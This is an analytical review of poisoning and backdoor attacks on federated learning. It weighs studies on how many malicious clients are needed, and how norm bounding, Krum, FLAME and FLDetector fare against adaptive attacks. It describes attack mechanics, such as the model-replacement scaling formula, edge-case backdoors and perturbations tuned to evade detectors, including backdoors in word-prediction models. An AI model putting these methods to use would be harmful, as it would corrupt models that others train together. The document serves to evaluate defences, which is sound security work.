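According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a single enormous update is enough to ruin a model under plain averaging and prevent any further learning. On FEMNIST, 0.01 percent of the population is three or four clients. A server that selects 50 of 34,000 clients per round would pick one of them about two or three times in 500 rounds, and the chance that it never picks one is roughly 10 percent. If a single such update ruins the model, about nine runs in ten should end with a useless one.

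The reported attack impact is based on peak accuracy, so it does not show damage done after the peak. If the first malicious update arrives in round 200, the model may already be close to its best accuracy, and the attack impact is small even if the model never recovers.

An operator can avoid the collapse by keeping the best version of the model, but only if the first malicious update comes late, and larger rounds make it come sooner. The experiments use 25 or 50 clients per round, but production systems may select up to 5,000, according to the same paper. With 5,000 clients per round and 0.01 percent of clients malicious, the first malicious client would appear after two or three rounds on average, when the best saved version would still be almost untrained. The chance that the first ten rounds include no malicious client would be below 1 percent.

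The researchers' own tests with 1 percent malicious clients support this. Selecting more clients per round made model poisoning more harmful under plain averaging, but made no noticeable difference for the other attacks or under the robust rules. They explain that a larger round is more likely to include a compromised client, but they do not apply this reasoning to their main result that production systems with plain averaging are highly robust.

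They also say that result contradicts earlier work, including Blanchard and colleagues' proof that a single malicious client can dictate the average. But the proof concerns a round in which the malicious client takes part, while the experiments show that a model can train well when the server happens to select only honest clients.

### Robust rules and limits on local data

The evidence is much stronger for rules that limit the effect of one enormous update. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against data poisoning and several kinds of model poisoning, including a new attack that trains the model to increase its errors and then scales the update to get past the rule. For norm bounding, they assumed the attacker knew the threshold and sent updates of exactly that length.

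When the share of malicious clients was in the range they consider realistic, no attack lowered peak accuracy by more than 1 point. But at 0.01 percent, hardly any rounds include a malicious client, so such a test is easy for an aggregation rule to pass. The tests with 1 percent are more informative, because at least one malicious client takes part in 22 percent of rounds with 25 clients and 39 percent of rounds with 50. The losses still stayed below 1 point in most settings. Round size made no noticeable difference with these rules, so the result is also more likely to hold for rounds of 5,000 clients.

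Small effects could still add up over a long training run, so the researchers trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients malicious. They used the strongest model-poisoning attack on each aggregation rule. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm bounding lost up to 5 points. Attacks that push the model in a constant direction, as PoisonedFL does, may therefore still do some damage.

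The researchers nevertheless recommend norm bounding because it is simple and takes little computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients, while norm bounding only measures the length of each update. The rules that need more computation were also not always better at high malicious shares. With 10 percent of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding did.

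The abstract of Shejwalkar's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, describes federated learning as highly robust in practice "even when using simple, low-cost defenses". The results for norm bounding support that wording better than they support the claim about plain averaging.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest limiting how much data each client may use, as a defense against data poisoning. They consider up to 100 times the average amount realistic for an attacker, since a phone can process only so much data in a short round. Within this limit, and with a realistic share of malicious clients, data poisoning had negligible effects under the robust aggregation rules, while its effect under plain averaging depended on the dataset.

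The server can't inspect the data or count the examples, so the training software on each phone would have to enforce the limit. That works against an attacker who can only poison the data, but one who controls the software can ignore the limit.

Limited knowledge weakens data poisoning further. In one version of the attack, the attacker trains a substitute model and gives each example the label with the lowest probability under that model. An attacker who cannot see the shared model may not know its structure, and on FEMNIST the attack did less damage when the substitute's structure was different.

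### Hospitals and banks

With 50 organisations, one compromised organisation makes up 2 percent of every round, far above the limits for phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues nonetheless argue that model poisoning is impractical here, because the organisations have contracts with one another and professional staff to maintain their software. A dishonest member would risk legal action, and an outside attacker would need access to an organisation's systems throughout training. The researchers contrast this with ordinary data breaches, in which thieves may need only brief access and do not change how the systems work.

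They therefore tested only data poisoning, in a system of 50 organisations that all take part in every round. The attackers are some of the patients or customers whose data the organisations collect, and each supplies 100 times as much data as an average person. In one version of the experiment, the attackers are spread evenly across the organisations, so honest people's data outweigh theirs within each one. In the other, the attackers are concentrated in a few organisations, and the honest organisations outweigh those few. Neither version noticeably affected the model, even with plain averaging.

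This shows that a few dishonest patients are unlikely to ruin a model that many hospitals train together, but not what one dishonest hospital could do. Under plain averaging, such a hospital could send an enormous update in the first round, with no random selection to delay it. The only argument for ignoring this threat is the one about contracts, staff and legal risk. The experiment also leaves out false data with plausible labels, which might pass a hospital's own checks.

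### Fake clients at a dollar each

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out. In their view, a company that lets in millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept this assumption for Gboard and Siri but suggest that fake clients may find it easier to enter applications built on third-party software. Houmansadr co-wrote both papers.

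Mozaffari and colleagues compare attackers who use only fake clients, only compromised clients, or a mixture. They imagine a system that runs on devices such as traffic cameras or wi-fi routers. The attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1. Only one device in 100 already runs the target application and holds genuine data, and the seller doesn't know which ones, so an attacker who wants 200 compromised clients has to buy about 20,000 devices. A fake client can run on any device, so each one costs $1.

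The mixed attacker compromises one to five genuine clients and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients use the generated images to estimate what honest updates look like. The attacker then applies the method that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed for a known aggregation rule.

One experiment starts with 1,000 clients who share the CIFAR10 photographs. The server selects 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds and combines their updates with the median. Twenty percent of the clients are malicious. Without an attack, the model reaches a peak accuracy of 76.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

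| Attacker | Honest clients | Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | 1,000 | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| Mixed | 999 | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Mixed | 997 | 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| Mixed | 995 | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised clients only | 800 | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

A peak accuracy of 10.6 percent means that the model was hardly better than guessing in any round. By this estimate, a mixed attacker can cause nearly as much damage for $250 as an attacker who spends $20,000 on compromised clients. The differences among the mixed attackers are too small to rank them, because their results varied by about 6 points between runs.

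The single compromised client in the second row had very little data, with only one picture of an airplane and none for three of the ten classes. The generator mostly reproduced the airplane picture with some noise. Even so, peak accuracy was almost 20 points lower than with fake clients alone.

Genuine data may not explain all of that difference, because the attackers also used different methods. The attacker with only fake clients used MPAF, which ignores the aggregation rule, while the others used a method designed for the median. In another experiment, with 10 percent malicious clients, a few genuine images were not enough by themselves. When the attacker copied the images of five compromised clients to the fake ones, the attack impact was 11 points, compared with 27 for MPAF and 43 with generated images. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that the copied images produced updates too similar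 to one another.

The damage also depends heavily on the dataset. With the same rule and malicious share on FEMNIST, the attack impact was about 6 points for fake clients, 11 for the mixed attackers and 14 for compromised clients. The attack with compromised clients would have cost $68,000, because FEMNIST has 3,400 clients.

The cost estimate leaves out the engineering work and the effort of avoiding detection, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider major obstacles. It is also for a small system, with a thousand honest clients. With a million, the attacker would need 250,000 fake clients to reach 20 percent, at a cost of $250,000. Taking over 20 percent of a million genuine clients would cost $20 million under the same assumptions. A mixed attack would cost about as much as the fake clients alone, if data from a handful of compromised clients were still enough.

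Mozaffari and colleagues write in their introduction that studies of attackers with only compromised clients assume the attacker controls less than 1 percent of clients, but the lowest share in their own experiments is 5 percent. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about such attackers at realistic shares. The results are more useful for systems that anyone can join, where 20 percent can be a realistic share, especially if the population is small.

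### Other ideas of a realistic share

Researchers who criticise unrealistic assumptions disagree about what share of malicious clients is realistic. Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024), in *BadSampler*, object to earlier attacks that need too many malicious clients. In their own attack, each malicious client uses only correctly labelled data and trains on the examples that the model finds hardest, which makes the model forget what it has learned about other examples. They describe any share below 20 percent as realistic and, citing production settings, allow up to 10 percent in their threat model. Ten percent is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for data poisoning, and on Gboard it would mean 100 million phones.

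*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* recommends assuming that an attacker controls 1 to 10 percent of clients. Its simulation has only 100 clients, so the smallest share it could test was 1 percent, or one client.

In other respects, that study's design is closer to practice than most. The server selects ten clients per round at random and uses plain averaging. The datasets contain images, text and tables. In the study's "practical" condition, clients hold different kinds of data, slower devices train for less time, and some updates never reach the server. Malicious clients can see one another's updates but not the honest ones. The study measures the damage from untargeted attacks as the average loss of accuracy over the last tenth of training, and also reports how much that loss varies, so a late collapse would show up.

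However, the 2026 version reports no results for untargeted attacks. It leaves them out as incomplete, although the software includes Min-Max, label flipping, sign flipping and several other such attacks. Its conclusion that idealised experiments overstate the risk of poisoning is therefore based only on results for backdoor attacks.

The study also doesn't allow malicious clients to enlarge their updates, on the grounds that this visibly lowers the model's accuracy. This restriction makes sense for a backdoor attacker who wants to stay hidden, but an untargeted attacker wants to lower the accuracy, and enlarging an update is the easiest way to do that under plain averaging.

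### What federated learning platforms offer

Whether a few malicious clients can ruin a real system therefore depends heavily on whether its server limits the length of updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists the features of 14 software platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer averaging, but the paper lists a robust rule for only three.

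| Platform | Organisation | Robust rules listed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM FL | IBM | Krum |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| Flower | University of Cambridge | Bulyan, Krum |
| TFF, FLUTE, FATE, MindSpore FL, PySyft, FedLearner, PaddleFL | Google, Microsoft, WeBank, Huawei, OpenMined, ByteDance, Baidu | None |
| FedScale, FedML, FedLab, PFLlib | Universities | None |

The Bulyan rule builds on Krum and also discards extreme values for each parameter. Like Krum, it lowers accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR10, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 81.1 percent accuracy for Bulyan, 5.5 points less than for plain averaging. Norm bounding did not lower accuracy in that comparison, but the table does not list it for any platform.

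A platform that lists no robust rule may still be able to block an update multiplied by 10²⁰. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that the trained model reveals little about any one person. In federated learning, this usually involves shortening long updates before adding the noise, which is a form of norm bounding. The list shows only which features each platform offers, and an operator may not have switched them on.

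## Why do backdoor studies disagree about how few clients are enough?

If the server uses plain averaging, one malicious client in one round can be enough to plant a backdoor. Limiting the length of updates makes this much harder, unless the backdoor concerns inputs that honest clients rarely hold. Different assumptions about the length limit and the rarity of these inputs explain most of a dispute that ran from 2018 to 2020. Newer studies also disagree because they simulate populations of different sizes, give the attacker different knowledge and measure success at different times.

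### One enlarged update

An attacker who only trains on false data has little effect in a round with many clients, because averaging dilutes the malicious update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) overcame the dilution by enlarging the update, a method they called model replacement.

The attacker first trains a model, θ*, that does its normal task well but contains the backdoor. If the server averages n updates and applies a step size η, the attacker sends (n/η)(θ* − θ). With H as the sum of the honest updates, the new shared model is

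θ + (η/n) × [(n/η)(θ* − θ) + H] = θ* + (η/n)H.

Near the end of training, the honest updates largely cancel out, so the new model is almost exactly the attacker's target, θ*. For example, if the server averages ten updates with a step size of 1, an attacker who wants to raise one parameter by 0.2 sends 2 for that parameter. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.1, the parameter rises by 2.1/10, or 0.21.

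Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 photographs with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. They enlarged the update by a factor of 100 instead of ten, because their server moved only a tenth of the way towards the average model in each round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed, but when one malicious client submitted an enlarged update in one round, the backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100 percent and then gradually declined. Accuracy on other images did not suffer.

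They also trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users selected per round. Eight malicious clients were enough for an average success rate of 50 percent over 100 rounds, although on average only about one selection in that time would go to any of the eight. To do as well with data poisoning, an attacker would need 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5 percent of the population, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

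The attack needed far more clients when the server capped the size of each update and added noise. In a test with 1,000 clients per round, it worked only if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. The same paper can therefore support both "one client is enough" and "the attacker needs 5 percent of a round", depending on the aggregation rule.

### A limit on the length of updates

Sun and colleagues argued in 2019 that simple defences largely stop such attacks. One of these, norm bounding, limits each client's update to a maximum length B, so one client can change the average of n updates by at most B/n. In their main test of this defence, B was 3 and n was 30, which meant the attacker could move the model by at most 0.1 per round. The limit hardly affected honest training, because in most rounds 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2.

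The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens written by certain people as ones. One malicious client took part in every round, which corresponds to about 113 malicious clients among 3,383. Limiting each client's update to a maximum length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. A maximum of 5 did not stop it, but that limit worked better when the server also added a little noise. Without a limit, the attack's success depended largely on the share of clients that were malicious, and the attack weakened when that share was below 1 percent.

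*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the experiment. Without a defence, the backdoor worked about 88 percent of the time after 300 rounds. Limiting updates to a length of 5 and adding noise reduced this to 16 percent. Limiting the length of updates was less effective on text from Reddit comments, where three backdoors still succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time.

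In the photo experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, only the attacker had training images with the backdoor feature. Sun and colleagues also changed this assumption. They let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, so honest training could repair the model.

### Inputs that honest clients rarely hold

In 2020, Wang and colleagues replied with edge-case backdoors, which target unusual inputs. One made the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Another made it read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The second is similar enough to the experiment by Sun and colleagues that the two studies' assumptions can be compared.

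| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,383, with 30 per round | 3,383, with 30 per round |
| Malicious participation | One client in every round | One client in every tenth round |
| Maximum length of an update | 3 | 2 |
| Targeted sevens | Written by people in the dataset | From old church records |
| Honest clients hold correct examples? | Yes | No |
| Result | The limit stopped the backdoor | The backdoor got past the limit |

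The attacker in the right-hand column succeeded despite taking part less often and facing a lower limit. The two groups used different neural networks, so a length of 2 in one experiment isn't exactly comparable with a length of 3 in the other. But Wang and colleagues also tested the disputed assumption directly, by giving honest clients some of the unusual examples with correct labels. The backdoor became less effective in all five of their tasks, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples.

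The attacker's access mattered too. Attackers who chose their own updates, and kept them small enough, got past all five defences tested, including Krum and Multi-Krum. Those who could only poison their data still got past norm bounding, but on the photographs they failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. But Krum also rejected honest clients. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, it never selected their updates.

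The two groups' findings are compatible. Norm bounding can stop a backdoor that targets ordinary sevens, which would affect many users. A backdoor that targets unusual handwriting is harder to stop but affects few people, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, although those few may all belong to the same minority.

### Why honest training may not remove a backdoor

An untargeted attack has to make the model worse on data that most honest clients hold, so their updates keep counteracting it. But if no honest client has a photograph of a Southwest plane, honest updates do little to correct a backdoor that labels such planes "truck". *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for why models forget edge-case backdoors more slowly.

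A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a malicious client takes part in every tenth round and adds one unit of strength to the backdoor each time, while honest training removes a fraction r of the backdoor's strength each round. Just after each malicious update, the strength approaches 1/(1 − (1 − r)¹⁰). If r is 20 percent, it levels off at about 1.1 units. If r is 1 percent, it reaches about 10.5, and if r is zero, it grows without limit. Norm bounding reduces what each malicious update adds, but it does not make honest training remove the backdoor any faster. The calculation fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that less frequent participation only delayed their backdoors.

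Under plain averaging, a backdoor has no such advantage, since one enormous update can also ruin the whole model. The backdoor attacker's task is harder, because the rest of the model has to keep working. The advantage appears when the server limits each update. With 1 percent malicious clients, the untargeted attacks tested by Shejwalkar and colleagues mostly reduced accuracy by less than one point under robust rules, while several backdoor attacks have succeeded almost completely with the same share.

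### A single client out of 100

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor attack with a single malicious client. The backdoor responds to a small pattern, called a trigger, that the attacker adds to an image. To imitate the variety among honest clients, the malicious client trains several copies of the shared model in different ways and looks for a trigger that fools every copy. It then trains on images that carry the trigger and a false label. The attacker sees the shared model but not the honest updates or the defence.

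There are 100 clients, and the server selects ten per round. The attack starts from a trained model and lasts 50 rounds, so the server selects the malicious client five times on average. The table gives the average success rate on CIFAR10 over the ten rounds after the attack. The last column gives the rate for A3FL, an earlier attack that also adapts its trigger, with one malicious client.

| Aggregation rule or defence | DOPA, mild heterogeneity | DOPA, extreme heterogeneity | A3FL, mild heterogeneity |
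|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Norm bounding, threshold 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Median | 100% | 76% | 13% |
| FLAME | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| FLTrust | 46% | 38% | 25% |
| Krum | 43% | 47% | 11% |

Under plain averaging, a single malicious client was enough for A3FL only when heterogeneity was mild. When heterogeneity was extreme, the attack's success rate fell to 17 percent.

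The "single client" here is 1 percent of the population and 10 percent of the participants in every round it joins. If the server instead selected 1,000 of a million phones per round, a single malicious phone would have only a 5 percent chance of being selected at any point in 50 rounds, and its update would count for a thousandth of the average. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one dishonest member of a small group than about one hacked phone.

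This attacker can also alter the image when the model is in use, a power that the earlier edge-case attackers did not need. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers are unlikely to appear naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that someone with this ability may not need a backdoor, because suitable changes to an image can fool an unmodified model. The main results for DOPA do not include the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from poisoning. The lower success rates under Krum and FLTrust suggest that poisoning contributes a good deal, since the trigger alone should work about equally well whichever aggregation rule was used in training.

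### An attacker who sees everything

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker as much knowledge as possible. The attacker sees every honest update before sending the malicious ones and knows the defence and all its settings. Up to eight of the 20 clients are malicious, the most that Krum's guarantee allows.

They argue that existing defences leave a gap. Filters and robust rules catch updates that differ strongly from the honest ones, while retraining the shared model on clean data removes backdoors that changed it only slightly. An attacker can aim for a change too small for the first kind of defence to catch and too large for the second to remove. They therefore combined both kinds, with the server retraining the model on 2,000 clean images, fewer than an average client holds. The table shows their results on CIFAR10.

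| Defence | Fewest malicious clients that break it | Success rate at that number | With clean retraining added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 1 client breaks it |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5% | 4 clients break it |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | Holds against 8, success rate 26.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 clients break it |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | Holds against 8, success rate 13.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | Holds against 8, success rate 35.5% |

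Median of means averages the updates within each random group and takes the median of those averages. Multi-Metrics chooses the 30 percent of updates that look most trustworthy on several measures of distance.

A defence "holds" here if the backdoor works less than half the time. With Multi-Metrics and clean retraining, it still worked on 35.5 percent of the marked images. That is far from harmless, since older attacks not designed for these defences mostly achieved only 3 to 4 percent against the three successful combinations. The combinations also lowered the model's accuracy to between 75 and 80 percent, compared with about 83 to 85 percent for an undefended model under attack.

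Krum did comparatively well against DOPA, yet here a single client defeats it, probably in large part because the attacker knows the honest updates and can work out in advance which malicious update Krum would still select. But this knowledge doesn't explain every difference between the two studies. Against FLAME, DOPA reached 99 percent with one of ten clients in a round, while the attacker who knew the honest updates reached only 56 percent with two of 20. The attacks differ, and neither study ran the other's attack.

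### Success that varies between datasets

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* compared six backdoor attacks under plain averaging, with one to ten of 100 clients malicious. Its success rates are averages over the last tenth of training.

In the study's "practical" condition, several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR10 photographs, film reviews and news articles. Results on tabular data were much less consistent. On hospital records, the edge-case attack worked at every share of malicious clients tested, while three others, including model replacement, had much lower success rates. On customer purchases, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful, and the success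 rates of some attacks fluctuated widely even though their averages were high.

Model replacement relies on enlarged updates, which the study's threat model rules out, and this may partly explain why the attack did badly. The study attributes the gap between its practical and ideal conditions partly to random participation. But by its definitions, the two conditions differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections, so comparing them does not show how much random participation contributes.

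### How long the backdoor lasts

Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round. This makes sense if phones use each new version of the model while training continues. But an operator who releases only the final version needs to know whether the backdoor remains at the end of training. A high peak success rate does not show this, and neither does an average over the last rounds if malicious clients are still taking part.

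How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on when the attacker plants it. In a word-prediction test over 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time. Backdoors tied to common phrases disappeared sooner, though even a fairly weak one remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

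*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says that a backdoor planted by a single client may gradually vanish as the model forgets it. But DOPA's backdoor lasted long after the 50-round attack ended. Its success rate stayed near 100 percent until round 2,000 under some defences, and it remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

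How long a backdoor lasts also affects how many clients an attacker needs. With eight malicious clients among the 83,293 Reddit users, the server selects at least one of them in about 1 percent of rounds. If each such round plants a backdoor that lasts 20 rounds, about 17 percent of the model's versions contain it, compared with about 85 percent if it lasts 200 rounds. The attacker would need about 80 clients to reach 85 percent with a backdoor that lasts 20 rounds.

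## Does surviving simple attacks show that a defence is robust?

Surviving simple attacks shows little more than that those attacks failed. A defence can withstand random noise and flipped labels but fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs updates to get past it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attacker as one who uses knowledge of the complete defence and is restricted only by the threat model.

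### Stronger and weaker attackers

Call one attacker stronger than another if the first can do everything that the second can. An attacker who chooses updates directly is stronger than one who can only poison data, and an attacker who sees the honest updates is stronger than one who doesn't, as long as their other powers are the same. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one's best attack. If W is the worst damage an attacker could do to a particular defence, then

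W(weaker attacker) ≤ W(stronger attacker).

Researchers can rarely calculate W, since they would have to find the most damaging possible attack. A proof can set an upper limit on W, but an experiment can only show that W is at least as high as the damage measured. If a paper tries three attacks and the worst of them costs 4 points of accuracy, W is at least 4 points and could be 60. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction in terms of robustness, where attacks give an upper bound and proofs give a lower bound.

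| Finding about one attacker | Weaker attackers | Stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A proof limits the damage | The same limit holds | No conclusion |
| An attack succeeds | No conclusion | They can do at least as much damage |
| All the attacks tried fail | No conclusion | No conclusion |

A strong attacker's failure rules out success by a weaker one only if the strong attacker used the best attack available. An experiment can't establish that, which is why the last row is strict about weaker attackers.

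An experiment by Khan and colleagues illustrates both of the lower rows. They trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,477 users as clients and 50 selected per round. The server used plain averaging. The attack by Fang and colleagues did serious damage when 20 percent of clients were malicious, but had no effect when less than 2 percent were. Its success at 20 percent is therefore not evidence that it would work at 1 percent.

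Khan and colleagues also conclude that plain averaging is robust on a large scale, but their experiment shows only that one attack failed at these low shares. The same attacker could have wrecked the model with a single enormous update.

### More clients or more knowledge

Two attackers often can't be ranked by strength, because one controls more clients and the other knows more. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a backdoor worked against FLAME, the defence that shortens long updates and discards outlying ones.

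| Attacker | Backdoor success on CIFAR10 | Backdoor success on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of clients, knows the rule and the honest updates | 65% | 61% |
| 5% of clients, knows neither | 50% | 66% |
| 5% of clients, knows both | 75% | 84% |

Knowledge helped the attacker more than the extra clients did on CIFAR10, but less on FashionMNIST. A paper that tests only one of the first two attackers does not show whether the defence withstands the other. The attacker in the last row is stronger than both, so a guarantee against that attacker would cover all three.

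### Where the demand for adaptive tests comes from

The demand comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters, often very slightly, to fool a trained model. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues observed that other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. They called success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Existing attacks are tuned to existing defences, so an attack may fail against a new defence because of settings that a determined attacker could easily change.

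A defence that survives its designers' own adaptive attacks may not be robust either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 defences from leading conferences, although the designers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

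### Fifty papers on defences

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences in federated learning and found that about 40 percent relied on simple attacks, such as random noise, flipped labels, reversed signs and flipped bits. Based on their list of the papers, this figure appears to combine about 13 papers that used only such attacks with about seven more that added only a backdoor.

Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues had little choice but to test simple attacks, because their papers appeared before *A Little Is Enough* introduced its stealthier one. Both papers also contain proofs, which hold regardless of which attacks the researchers tried.

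How robust a defence appears can depend considerably on the attack used to test it. Khan and colleagues trained a model on FashionMNIST with the trimmed mean as the defence, 20 percent malicious clients and strong heterogeneity. Accuracy was 86 percent without an attack, 59 percent under Fang and colleagues' attack and 51 percent under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's.

An easy dataset can also make a strong attack look weak. When the server used the trimmed mean and 20 percent of clients were malicious, the attack by Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to 50 points on CIFAR10. MNIST was the most common dataset in the survey.

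### Getting past FLDetector

*FLDetector* (2022) introduced a defence of the same name that looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from one round to the next. The paper reported that the defence accurately detected malicious clients under several of the strongest attacks of the time.

The server first predicts what each client will send:

predicted update = previous update + H(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

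Here θₜ − θₜ₋₁ is the latest change in the shared model, and H is an estimate of how updates respond to such a change. The server averages the distance between the predicted and actual updates over recent rounds to get a suspicion score for each client. If the scores fall into separate groups, it removes the clients in the more suspicious group and restarts training.

Khan and colleagues designed an attack for this defence. Each malicious client makes the same prediction as the server and sends the predicted update plus a perturbation, P. The distance the server measures is then the length of P. The attacker sets this length to the average distance among the clients, so that a malicious client looks like an average one, and points P in a harmful direction. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the defence, as well as the honest updates to calculate the average.

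The table gives the results with 20 percent malicious clients. Each client sends a single gradient in the slower training method and trains for longer before reporting in the faster one.

| Dataset | Slower: malicious clients missed | Slower: honest clients removed | Faster: malicious clients missed | Faster: honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
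| CIFAR10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first MNIST case, the defence raised the malicious share of clients from 20 to 31 percent. It kept all 20 malicious clients and removed 36 of the 80 honest ones. Honest clients are removed because the attacker aims for the average, and many honest clients lie above it.

Khan and colleagues also tested smaller malicious shares, down to 5 percent. Across all 32 combinations of share, dataset and training method, FLDetector missed every malicious client in 20 and caught them all in two. Eight of the 20 complete failures were on FEMNIST and are weak evidence about the adaptive attack, because FLDetector had already missed every malicious client on that dataset in a simpler test, in which the researchers only added slight noise to the images or labels.

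These are errors in detection, and Khan and colleagues don't report how much the adaptive attack reduced accuracy. They did examine how such errors affect FedRecover, a method that tries to repair a poisoned model after the server has identified the malicious clients. On FEMNIST, accuracy was 82 percent without an attack and 66 percent with one. When they assumed that the server missed 30 percent of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 30 percent of the honest ones, FedRecover brought accuracy back only to between 67 and 70 percent.

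FLDetector has also failed against attackers who cannot see the honest updates. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors without knowing the aggregation rule or the honest updates. When 20 percent of clients were malicious, the backdoor worked on 100 percent of the marked images in FashionMNIST, 84 percent in CIFAR10 and 73 percent in FEMNIST. Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL's updates also evade FLDetector because their direction stays constant. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes the weakness of such defences to differences between the clients' data.

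Under the rule for successful attacks, these results also apply to any attacker with the same goal, more knowledge and at least the same powers, so they are stronger evidence against FLDetector than success by an attack that depends on full knowledge.

### Tailored attacks on newer rules

Yang and colleagues chose their target defences because these had held up well against earlier attacks. One was centered clipping, which in their implementation works like norm bounding. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR10 model under centered clipping, with 20 percent of clients malicious throughout.

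| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Label flipping | 52% |
| Sign flipping | 48% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 43% |
| Fang and colleagues, honest updates known | 21% |
| Yang and colleagues, honest updates known | 11% |

If testing had stopped after sign flipping, the reported drop in accuracy would have been 18 points. The last attack reduced the model almost to random guessing. It was nearly as effective when the attacker could not see the honest updates, leaving the model at 10 percent accuracy.

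Even the last row is only a lower bound on the possible damage, as a further test on FashionMNIST shows. An attacker who knew the clipping threshold, 10, and kept every update just within it lowered accuracy from 84 to 40 percent, while one who wrongly assumed a threshold of 1,000 lowered it to 10 percent. The better-informed attacker could have sent the same oversized updates, so the attack tailored to the threshold was not the best one available. The oversized updates probably did more damage because the attacker creates each update by adding a harmful part to an honest one. The harmful part makes up a larger share of an oversized update, and that share stays the same when the server scales the update down to 10.

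Attacking FLAME took more care because it checks both the length and the direction of each update. The attacker shortens a backdoored update to the permitted length, then turns it towards the average honest update until its angle to every honest update is no larger than the largest angle between two honest ones. On FashionMNIST, when 10 percent of clients were malicious and the attacker had full knowledge, this backdoor worked 95 percent of the time. An earlier attack that splits its trigger among several clients worked 1 percent of the time.

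A third target, MDAM, smooths each client's updates over time and averages the n − m that lie closest together. On FashionMNIST, the tailored backdoor worked 1 percent of the time when 5 or 10 percent of clients were malicious, but 99 percent of the time when 20 percent were. Testing MDAM with 10 percent malicious clients, even using an attack designed for it, would not have shown that it fails at 20 percent.

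A proof would avoid such surprises, but its guarantee has to be useful. Xie and colleagues describe provably robust defences as guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for a given number of malicious clients, whatever attack they use. Yang and colleagues tested a related defence, CRFL, which certifies that a trigger below a certain size cannot change the model's prediction for a particular test image. Under their attack, CRFL could not certify any image against triggers with a length above 0.0035, which is far below the length of a visible pattern.

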